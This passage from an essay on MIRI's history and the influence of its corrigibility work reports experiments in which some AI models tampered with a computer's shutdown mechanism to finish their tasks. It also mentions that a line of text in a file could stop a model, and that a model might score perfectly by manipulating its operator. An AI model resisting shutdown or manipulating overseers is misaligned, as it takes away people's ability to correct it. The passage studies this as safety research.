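Gemini usually obeyed genuine requests, but a line of text in a file could also stop it. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests, but without a signature to check, it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. The 2015 paper used a button in its example, so the question of whether a request was genuine did not arise. To accept correction, an agent that reads messages from many sources must work out who has the right to correct it. Researchers learned how much this matters by testing working systems.

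Biyani and colleagues also asked two other AI models to judge how much each recording looked like a test, because models may behave better when they think someone is testing them. On a scale from 0 to 1, recordings from the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 or more. Those based on real conversations scored 0.79, close to the average of 0.81 for ordinary use, so their results are a little easier to trust.

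However, the tests cover only a small part of what MIRI meant by corrigibility. They show whether a model stops when asked, but not whether it would try to prevent the request. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never asking. The models were also working on tasks that people had given them. A model with a goal of its own, the case that worried MIRI most, might resist much harder.

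Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested one of the missing conditions by giving models access to the shutdown mechanism of the computer they were working on. Some models tampered with it so that they could complete a series of small tasks. This is closer to the 2015 worry about an AI that interferes with its own off switch, although here too the models were only trying to finish their assigned work.

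### Comparing the two sets of work

The published ideas did much better than the private programme, but the two differed in more than secrecy. The private researchers were trying to invent a new basis for AI, while Hubinger and the corrigibility researchers mostly described problems, which is usually easier than solving them. A fairer comparison would need a group with similar people and a similar budget that tried to replace gradient descent in public.

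These two ideas are also among MIRI's most successful. In 2018 MIRI listed many other contributions, including logical induction, several theories of decision-making, and "reflective oracles", a mathematical device for agents that reason about one another. MIRI published these too, but most have had little influence on machine learning, so publishing an idea was not enough to get other researchers to use it.

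Other researchers mainly took from MIRI its descriptions of two problems, each of which can be stated in a sentence or two. Neither the test of o3 nor the shutdown tests used MIRI's mathematics of self-reference or uncertainty, and the Berkeley researchers wrote their own mathematics. This supports the view that MIRI could explain a confusion to outsiders long before it had a theory to offer them, but it is much weaker evidence that the theories were useful.

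MIRI's policy may also have made the private work look worse than it was. The institute could release a private result if it saw a particular benefit for safety, so good results could be published while failures stayed private. Results that seemed useful but dangerous would also have stayed private, and outsiders cannot know whether there were any. The employee who commented in 2025 thought people exaggerated how much of MIRI's silence was due to this danger.

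We mostly have to take MIRI's word for what happened. Its admission that it failed is believable because it had nothing obvious to gain from telling donors. Its explanations for the failure are harder to judge without seeing the research, and even Soares wasn't sure which one was right.

The 2015 corrigibility paper suggests one way that secrecy can hold back research. Its authors hadn't found a design that worked. If they had kept the paper private until they did, it might have stayed in MIRI's files as another unsuccessful project. Because they published the unsolved problem, Berkeley researchers could propose a partial answer, and others could show that real models sometimes fail even the simplest part of the problem.
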